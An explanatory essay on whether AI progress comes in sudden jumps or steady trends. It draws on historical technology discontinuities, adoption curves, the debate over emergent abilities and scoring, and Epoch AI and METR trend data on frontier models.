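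The *Great Eastern*, designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was 400 years ahead of the trend assuming constant percentage growth each year, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the curve that fits the British warships Grace uses for comparison. The percentage by which those warships grew each year had itself been rising. Their growth followed a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case in the late 1860s.

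The equation for self-improving AI software produces the same kind of curve when r is above 1. The curve for ships rises to infinity, but growth in ship size stalled after the *Great Eastern*. That ship ran at a loss for years, its owners never filled its holds, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

A jump can also be the start of a faster trend. In 1986, researchers found a superconductor in a class of materials that nobody had expected to work, and a related material set the 1987 record. The highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct had risen by 0.41 degrees a year before these discoveries, and it rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace saw a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see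 a jump should expect faster progress to follow, and may have less time to adjust than they hoped.

### What base rate follows?

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends in which someone already suspected a jump, so this share is likely to be higher than the share for technologies in general. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound, but adds that it followed some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps at other times.

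The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each, he concluded that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. He assumed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, leaving four of the 50, or roughly 10%.

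Both steps rest on his own judgment. Someone who worked on the AI Impacts study replied to the post that the group had examined seven of the technologies Sempere listed as plausible big jumps and had confirmed three. That would make his assumption of a third slightly too low. But an entry such as robotics covers many technologies, and a broad field is more likely to contain a jump than any one trend within it, so the rate for a single trend is probably lower. It is unclear whether the rate for a field or for a single trend applies to AI.

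The importance of large robust jumps also depends on how they are measured. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one per year, or 1% per decade, but these jumps made up about 14% of its total progress. AI advances far more in a year than bridges ever did, so the share of progress is probably the better guide for AI, although the choice of trends inflates it too.

Neither number covers the jumps that would matter most to people who deploy AI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, almost as much as GPT-5's score. A model only two years ahead of the trend could make a company's safety precautions obsolete, but AI Impacts would not have counted that jump. AI Impacts' data on chess programs, for instance, contain no ten-year jump, but its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes a jump of just over five years in 2007.

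That page applies the base rate to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. It finds no argument for a large jump convincing enough to raise the estimate above the low rate for other technologies, but regards the question as open. It also excludes measures that start from zero, because the first roller coaster, for example, was an infinite jump in the number of roller coasters. It argues that an important new kind of machine would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

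*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also relies on AI Impacts' count, and explains why large jumps should be rare where many people are working hard on a problem. Progress usually depends on solving several complementary smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one has a limited effect until the others catch up. The paper makes an exception for a change of paradigm, which could replace the whole set of problems with a new one. Yudkowsky expects such a change, so the base rate can lower confidence in his forecast but cannot refute it.

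A commenter on Sempere's post doubts that such charts are useful at all, because progress can look gradual to the few specialists who follow it and still surprise everyone else. European ships, for example, improved in small steps, but the Aztecs had no chance to see those improvements.

### From invention to use

Most people experience a new technology when they or those around them start to use it, and adoption often takes much longer than invention. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin is famous for transforming the cotton industry, but Grace finds that people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. Penicillin cured syphilis, but deaths from the disease fell fastest shortly before doctors could have used it widely.

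Economists often describe the spread of a technology with the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

y = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t0)))

Here y is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by time t. The ceiling K is the share that will eventually adopt it. The midpoint t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, g is the initial growth rate, and e is about 2.718. The number of users grows at the rate g × (1 − y/K). While there are few users, this rate is almost g, and growth is nearly exponential. The rate falls to half of g at the midpoint and approaches zero near the ceiling.

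The economist Zvi Griliches made the curve famous in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Hybrid seed gave American farmers higher yields, but they had to buy new seed every year. Griliches fitted separate curves to different states and districts to compare when adoption began, how fast it went and at what level it stopped. Iowa farmers went from planting hybrids on 10% of their corn land to 90% in about four years, or a g of about 1.1. In Alabama, adoption began about a decade later, moved more slowly and headed for a lower ceiling.

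Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each region, and they started where they could sell the most seed. Farmers switched faster and more completely where the hybrids added more value per acre.

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted adopters by when they adopted into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). Innovators can cope with a failed experiment, whereas the two majority groups wait for people they trust to try the product first. The percentages are shares of everyone who will eventually adopt, so nobody can tell whether today's users are early adopters or half of the final market until adoption is nearly over.

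Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, gave a reason for the S shape in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). His model has two sources of new users. Some people respond to advertising or news, however few others have the product. The rest imitate those who already have it:

new users per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

N is the number of users so far, M is the eventual number, p is the strength of outside influence, and q is the strength of imitation. Suppose M is 100 million, p is 0.03 and q is 0.4. At first, advertising and news bring in users at a rate of 3 million a year. At 50 million users, the rate is 11.5 million a year, mostly through imitation. At 90 million, it is down to 3.9 million a year because only 10 million potential users are left. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve, which can't start from zero users because there is nobody to imitate.

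### Why factories took forty years

Neither model explains why a technology may have little effect even after people have bought it. The economist Paul David examined one such case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

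The delay came largely from the design of the factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, owners who switched to electricity often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run only those they needed, and move production into lighter, single-story buildings.

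Few owners would tear down a working factory to adopt the new layout, so many waited until the old factory wore out. Architects and engineers also needed years of experience with the new design. Electricity had very little measurable economic value in 1900, but manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

### Early data cannot reveal the ceiling

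Even where adoption follows a perfect logistic curve, the early part of the curve contains almost no information about where it will level off. For example, two technologies might each have 1% of firms as users today and start with a growth rate g of 0.69, so the number of users nearly doubles each year at first. One could still level off at 20% of firms and the other at 100%.

| Years from now | Share of firms, ceiling 20% | Share of firms, ceiling 100% |
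|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 19.6% | 91.2% |

After two years, adoption of the two technologies differs by 0.4 percentage points. A random survey of 1,000 firms has a margin of error of more than one point, so it could not reliably detect the difference. Even perfect data would not help much, because the growth rate is also unknown. A technology with a ceiling of 100% and initial growth of 89% a year would also rise from 1% to 3.5% in two years. An analyst with only those two readings could not rule out either ceiling, though one is five times as high as the other.

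The ceiling becomes visible only once growth slows, and even then the slowdown may be temporary. A product can reach nearly everyone who wants its present version and then gain new users because it improves, gets cheaper or appears in software they already own. The same difficulty arises when researchers fit S-curves to AI models' test scores.

### How far has AI spread?

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is a recent example. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects the company's disclosures, which begin with 100 million weekly users in November 2023. The number reached 400 million in February 2025, about 700 million in July and 800 million in October. It then took four months to pass 900 million and another six to pass one billion, in August 2026.

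Monthly growth had fallen from about 4.5% in the summer of 2025 to less than 2%. In the logistic model, the growth rate falls in a straight line as the number of users rises, and extending that line to zero gives a ceiling of about 1.1 billion. ChatGPT passed that ceiling within weeks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September, after gaining roughly 100 million in each of two 30-day periods. OpenAI still gave the figure as more than 1.2 billion in December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Growth may have paused again, or OpenAI may be waiting to reach the next round number before updating the figure. All these figures are OpenAI's own, and they count anyone who uses the product once a week.

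About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or one in twelve of its weekly users. Estimates of how far AI has spread therefore depend on what counts as using it, especially for businesses.

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025, it broadened the question to any business function, including marketing and accounting. Under the new question, 17.3% of businesses used AI in November 2025 and 24.6% around the end of September 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consulting firm Kent Applied.

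The change in wording makes longer comparisons misleading. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted both series by firm size and marked them as not comparable. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 13% used AI in September 2025 under the old question, and 40.7% did in October 2026 under the new one. Joining the two series would show adoption tripling in a year, but much of that rise may come from the wording.

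He made the chart because one from September 2025, by the investment company Apollo Global Management, had seemed to show that AI adoption by large firms was falling. In the new series, adoption has risen steadily for firms of every size. The rise has not slowed yet, so the data are compatible with almost any ceiling above the present level.

Other surveys find far more users. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a provider of company cards, whose customers are not a random sample of businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses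 reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training program used AI. People who join such a program are probably more open to new methods than the average small-business owner.

The surveys' results differ much less on how deeply firms use AI. Only 15% of respondents in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their main operations. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

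Firms may be making such shallow use of AI because they have not yet reorganized their work around it, like the factories that bought an electric motor but kept their belts, or because AI is not worth much to most of them. The data so far are consistent with both explanations.

### Does slow adoption limit the speed of change?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use evidence from past technologies to argue that AI will bring gradual change. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Faster invention does not by itself speed up the other two. Developers have to turn a general model into a product that works reliably in a particular job, and organizations then have to change their routines, training and rules around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to be slowest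 where errors are dangerous, as in medicine.

Their argument does not depend on AI ceasing to improve. A much better model may reach a hospital as a software update, but the hospital still has to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes. They therefore consider the number of people who have tried a chatbot a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy.

Software spreads more easily than electric motors. ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022, and nobody had to rebuild anything to try it. But AI Impacts points out that people who get a new program usually have a slightly worse one already, so they feel little urgency to switch. If AI improves gradually, each version replaces one that is almost as good, and adoption should be gradual too. If human-level AI appeared when nothing close to it existed, it might spread very quickly because it would be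 so much more valuable than what computers do now. The slow adoption of past technologies is therefore weaker evidence about what would follow a jump in capability than about what would follow gradual progress.

A more serious objection is that AI companies can adopt their own models without waiting for anyone else. They have no old factory to replace and usually need no regulator's permission to use a model internally. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research that AI does with little supervision rose by 25 percentage points in about half a year, while the share of American businesses that use AI at all rose by about seven points in nearly a year. If AI speeds up AI research, the feedback loop could run its course in a few laboratories while most firms are still in the early stages of adopting AI.

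*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends this argument to research in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate. The paper concludes that this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. A small number of research organizations could put the new AI workforce to use, so the first effects would not depend on ordinary firms.

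The objection is strongest for software, where an AI system can write, test and install a program entirely on a computer. For a new drug or battery, researchers have to run physical trials and companies have to build plants, so the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe still occur, but at a later stage. These delays may be shorter if AI helps plan the trials and the plants, but the history of electrification gives no way to estimate by how much.

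AI laboratories also depend on adoption for money. Mediasat puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion in its latest quarter and OpenAI's at about $10 billion a quarter. This income helps pay for chips. Investors can cover a shortfall for some years, but they do so because they expect many more customers. If adoption plateaued at a low level, the companies would have less to spend on computing power. How much that would slow their research depends on how far better software can make up for fewer chips.

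## Tests of AI models: when steady improvement looks sudden

The *Great Eastern* was an undisputed jump in size because ships can be measured in tons. AI ability has no such natural unit, and the best-known dispute about jumps in AI is largely about how researchers score that ability.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

By 2022, researchers knew that enlarging a language model improves its text prediction in a very regular way. Some abilities did not seem to follow this pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results.

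"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots each model's score against the computation used to train it, with computation on a logarithmic scale. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero even as training computation grew by several factors of ten. Then the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did far better. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

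The largest GPT-3 model failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design, later did better than chance on the same test. If enlarging a model can give it an ability that smaller models lacked entirely, a dangerous ability could also appear without warning.

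Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability has a fixed threshold. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same behavior from smaller models of a different type. Wei and colleagues also suspected that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance.

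### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general explanation. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, and the scorer accepts an answer only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent of each other, then:

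score ≈ p^L

The same formula applies to a task with ten steps that must all succeed.

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Going from an average of five correct steps in ten to eight adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while going from eight to 9.9 adds almost 80. A short test exaggerates the contrast because, with 100 questions, a model that gets half the steps right would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

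Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. Performance improved steadily with model size if they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some problems entirely right.

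Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. A model may raise the probability it assigns to the right answer from 5% to 30% and still get no credit, because it assigns 40% to a wrong one. Its score improves only when the right answer becomes the most probable. Many of the claims of emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, where more than 92% of the reported abilities appeared under multiple-choice grading or exact matching. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced LaMDA's multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared.

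Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps deliberately. When small networks are trained to compress and reconstruct images, their errors shrink gradually as the networks get larger. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly.

### When the user needs the whole task

Partial credit shows how a model is improving, but a person who needs the answer to a sum cannot use one with only four correct digits out of five. In the ten-step example, a user whose system succeeds at 90% of steps must check every result, because about two in three are wrong. At 99%, only about one in ten is wrong, and checking a sample may be enough. The user's work changes abruptly even though the success rate per step rose by nine percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends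 on what people want, and say that their results do not rule out genuine emergent abilities.

This explanation makes some jumps easier to foresee. Someone who knew that the success rate per step was rising from 0.90 towards 0.99 could have calculated when the whole task would become feasible. For a task with 100 steps, a success rate of 0.99 per step gives a 37% chance of completing the whole task, and 0.999 gives 90%. Each time the error rate per step halves, the length of task that a model completes half the time roughly doubles. In this way, a steady fall in errors could lengthen METR's time horizons exponentially.

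The forecast assumes that errors are independent, but they are not really, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. One difficult step can also hold back the whole task. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time, the average of about 0.90 would suggest a 35% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 9%. That chance will rise in proportion to the success rate on the tenth step, which is a small version of Yudkowsky's missing ingredient. An evaluator who wants early warning of a dangerous ability therefore has to score the steps separately and focus on the worst one.

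### Jumps that remain under better scoring

Some abrupt changes still appear under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares the exam scores of models saved at different points in training with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. Two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer, showed the same turning point. This contradicts the idea that continuous scoring always removes emergence, although improvement that starts at a definite point can still be gradual.

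Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Training starts from random numbers, and developers normally train a large model only once. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of small models from different random starting points to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the copies split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, so the average over all copies rose more smoothly than the most common result, which jumped at a certain size.

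Anyone who trained one model at each size could have seen either a jump or steady progress, depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create them. Some of the improvement was sudden, since models with fewer than three layers never learned the longer sums and some with three layers did. But most copies succeeded only at a size well above this minimum.

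Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of publicly available language models. They made 80 copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset part of each, and retrained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the material, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others did at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached roughly the level of guessing. Copies of a model three times as large did not split at 10%. Much of what these copies learned was how to answer a multiple-choice question, and partial retraining only approximates training from scratch. No one knows whether the largest models vary as much from run to run, because repeating their training would cost too much.

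Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites similar transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. It adds that researchers still cannot tell in general which changes in behavior reflect a new internal mechanism.

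*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that before calling an ability emergent, researchers use a continuous score where they can, separate easy from hard questions, vary the wording, and remove worked examples from the prompt. It also recommends looking for internal measures that start to change before the visible jump. If such a measure exists, a developer might see an ability coming by testing copies of the model saved during training, but not by testing only the finished model.

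### Can smaller models give warning?

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with about a thousandth as much computation. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate. Taking the logarithm undoes much of the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. If a solution has L parts that must all be right, and each is right independently with probability p, the success rate is p^L and its logarithm is L × log p. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even while the average improved smoothly.

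Researchers have since tried to predict individual abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two methods. The first, PassUntil, samples a model's answers until one is correct, which reveals success rates too low to appear in an ordinary test. Researchers use these rates to predict how larger models will do. In the second method, they give smaller models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size. They measure how far this size threshold moves and estimate where it would be without the extra training.

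Neither method makes prediction routine. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks followed a reliable trend with scale. Better metrics reduce this irregularity but don't eliminate it. Their own experiments suggest that small models are more informative than careless experiments make them look. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each update. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they found no regular relation between size and loss. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate relation, starting from models with only four million parameters.

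That result concerns loss, which is easier to predict than performance on a task. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they learned from the same data, but this does not show in advance what those abilities will be. Their largest test model had 268 million parameters, about 1/650 as many as GPT-3. Developers also train models further after the main phase. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can change task performance a great deal without changing the amount of computation on which a forecast is based. For now, developers can often predict average performance over many problems, but the ability that matters most for safety may be one that improves irregularly.

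### Crashing waves or rising tides?

Most of these experiments use school-like questions or toy problems. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues from the MIT FutureTech group looked for jumps in ordinary work. They compared two patterns. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, they get somewhat better at nearly everything.

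The study covers 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The researchers had a language model write short, self-contained examples of each task and collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. Each worker judged five models' answers to the same example, which produced 60,845 ratings in total.

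The scale ran from 1 to 9. A score of 1 meant starting from scratch, and scores of 4 to 6 meant that the answer was useful after editing. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer unchanged, as just good enough. An 8 meant that it matched the average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better. Mertens and colleagues counted 7 or above as success, which the models achieved 60% of the time. They scored at least 8 in 49.7% of cases and 9 in 27%.

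To see how success depends on a task's length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 100%:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(T)

P is the probability of success and T is the time, in minutes, that the worker said a person would need. The formula gives about 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a task of about 17 hours. Starting from the average of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowers the probability of success by only about 6.6 percentage points.

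Job tasks evidently don't behave like the ten-step example. If a task ten times as long were a chain of ten pieces that each succeeded 60% of the time, the whole would succeed 0.6% of the time. But many of the extra hours may go into reading or typing, which a model does quickly, and a manager may accept a report with a weak paragraph. Success falls much more steeply on METR's software tasks than on job tasks. At the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate from METR's data, making a task ten times as long would reduce success from 60% to about 34%. They think the main reason is that software tasks are more deterministic. They also consider errors in workers' time estimates, but the estimates would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

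The best models improved quickly. On tasks of about an hour and a half, they succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates on short and long tasks rose by similar amounts. Over the same period, the task length at which the models succeed 60% of the time grew about fortyfold. That growth is so large because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so even a tiny improvement in success rates translates into a huge gain in length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

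Success rates varied by job family, from 49.8% in legal work to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Success was clearly lower on longer tasks in about half of the job families and had no reliable relation to task length in the rest. Larger models had their greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, while newer models were better than older ones at tasks of every length.

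Some features of the study probably favor finding a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen the O*NET tasks and kept those where it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. This removed 37% of the tasks, including many on which models would have failed completely. Every example also had to contain all the information needed to solve it, and the models could write at most 700 words. The test therefore excluded tasks that depend on opening files, using software or negotiating with a colleague over several days. Workers judged the text without using it, so they may have missed errors that would matter later.

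The newest of the models were more than a year old by late 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that later models usually build on the abilities measured in earlier ones, whereas a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date. The 70% is best read as a minimum for current models on such tasks. The flat curve may still hold, since it hardly changed between the older and newer models in the study, but nobody has checked whether it does for agents that can work with tools for hours.

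### How jumps add up to a smooth average

Zheng, Ren and He (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Program Distillation*. They asked ten language models to write programs for 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Pong. In each run, a model started with a simple program, tested changes to it and kept those that raised the score. The score improved in 244 of the 270 runs. On average, the first successful change brought 68.7% of a run's total gain. The median was 90.9%, and in almost a third of the runs the first successful change brought the entire gain.

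Most of the large gains came from changes to a program's structure. Both structural changes and adjustments to the program's numbers succeeded about a third of the time. But 12.8% of attempted structural changes each produced at least a quarter of the run's total gain, compared with 2.3% of attempted numerical adjustments. For example, a model that finds the right way to balance a pole solves most of the problem in one step, and only fine adjustments remain.

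These jumps occurred in the programs, while the language models stayed the same. The starting programs were also deliberately poor, averaging 0.204 out of 1, so the first sensible idea could improve them a lot. The study is therefore weak evidence that a new generation of AI will suddenly surpass the last. The ten models' final scores, averaged across all 27 tasks, look smooth. They range from 0.443 to 0.728, and no model is more than 0.07 ahead of the next.

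Averages hide jumps when the jumps happen at different times. Suppose AI's chance of success on each of 6,000 tasks jumps from 0% to 100% in a single day, and these days are spread evenly over ten years. The average success rate then rises by ten points a year in an almost straight line. But if 1,500 of the tasks all depend on one missing ability, the average jumps by 25 points on the day a model acquires it.

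The smooth rise that Mertens and colleagues found is evidence that no single missing ingredient held back a large share of the tasks they tested. It is much weaker evidence about any one task, because they had at most two examples of each, with answers from five models per example, and so could not follow a particular task from one generation of models to the next. Their conclusion that workers are unlikely to be taken by surprise is reasonable for someone whose job combines dozens of tasks. But a translator or bookkeeper whose income depends on two or three tasks could still see a model go from useless to good enough between one release and the next.

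## Trend data on frontier models

Two long-running series track the strongest AI models across releases. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into one score, and METR's time horizon measures success on software tasks by how many hours the tasks take humans. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. In November 2026, METR reported that progress at one company, Anthropic, had sped up again, but Anthropic has kept most of the evidence secret.

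### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI cannot simply average each model's test scores, because a model that took mostly easy tests would come out too high. It instead estimates a capability C for every model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for every benchmark. It chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.3, a model ten points weaker should score about 5%, and one ten points stronger about 95%. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as models released between them were tested on some benchmarks from each set.

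The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales the other scores relative to those two. Calling a model with 160 points 7% better than GPT-5 is therefore meaningless, but differences in points can be compared. Cunningham and colleagues equate 6.5 points with 2.7 times as much effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. By that conversion, 14 points a year is roughly an 8.5-fold yearly increase, so a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in effective computing power.

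GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and fifteen months later the record was only 130. Then reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's o1 reached 143 in December 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by six points a year, which would have brought the record to 133 by then, so o1 was about 1.6 years ahead of the old trend. Since then the record has risen in an almost straight line, to 150 in August 2025, 162 in June 2026 and 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

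In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It links the acceleration to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. The first reasoning models came out five months after that date, so either the estimated date is slightly early or something else also contributed. Either way, the index shows a jump followed by a faster trend, as Grace found for superconductors.

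The index is too imprecise to show a modest acceleration quickly. For Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, Epoch AI's 90% interval is 159 to 166, or almost three months of progress in either direction. Uneven skills can also persist from one generation of models to the next. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models have usually been better at programming than their overall scores suggest.

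### METR's time horizon

METR fits a similar curve to each model's results, but uses the time a skilled person needs as the measure of difficulty:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table combines METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's scores. Most of the horizons are the rounded figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026).

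| Model | Released | Index score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that time horizons doubled about every 196 days across the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days for models since 2024. The essay *METR Time Horizons* interprets the same update as tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Epoch AI, using data up to late 2025, found that growth sped up in October 2024, but by only 40%. All three estimates show faster growth, but the size of the increase depends on the starting date and on a few recent models.

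The two series also differ over the next period, when progress was steady on the index but accelerated on METR's chart. The horizon doubled about once every five index points between GPT-4 and o1, and once every two and a half points between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the acceleration would disappear if the true value were five hours.

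Horizons are much shorter for users who need reliable results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50% horizon was almost five hours, but its 80% horizon was just 27 minutes. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, which gives horizons of about seven minutes at 90% success and about seven seconds at 99%. METR cannot check the last figure, and faulty tasks may cause some of the failures. Still, a 50% horizon of almost five hours is no reason to leave a model unsupervised for that long.

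METR considers any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so in May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR can only place a model's horizon between the tasks it solves and the tasks it fails, and the best models fail too few for a reliable estimate. With the same β as before, a model with a 16-hour horizon solves half of all 16-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon solves 60%. METR would need about a hundred such tasks to distinguish the two with confidence, and its original set had only 170 tasks of all lengths.

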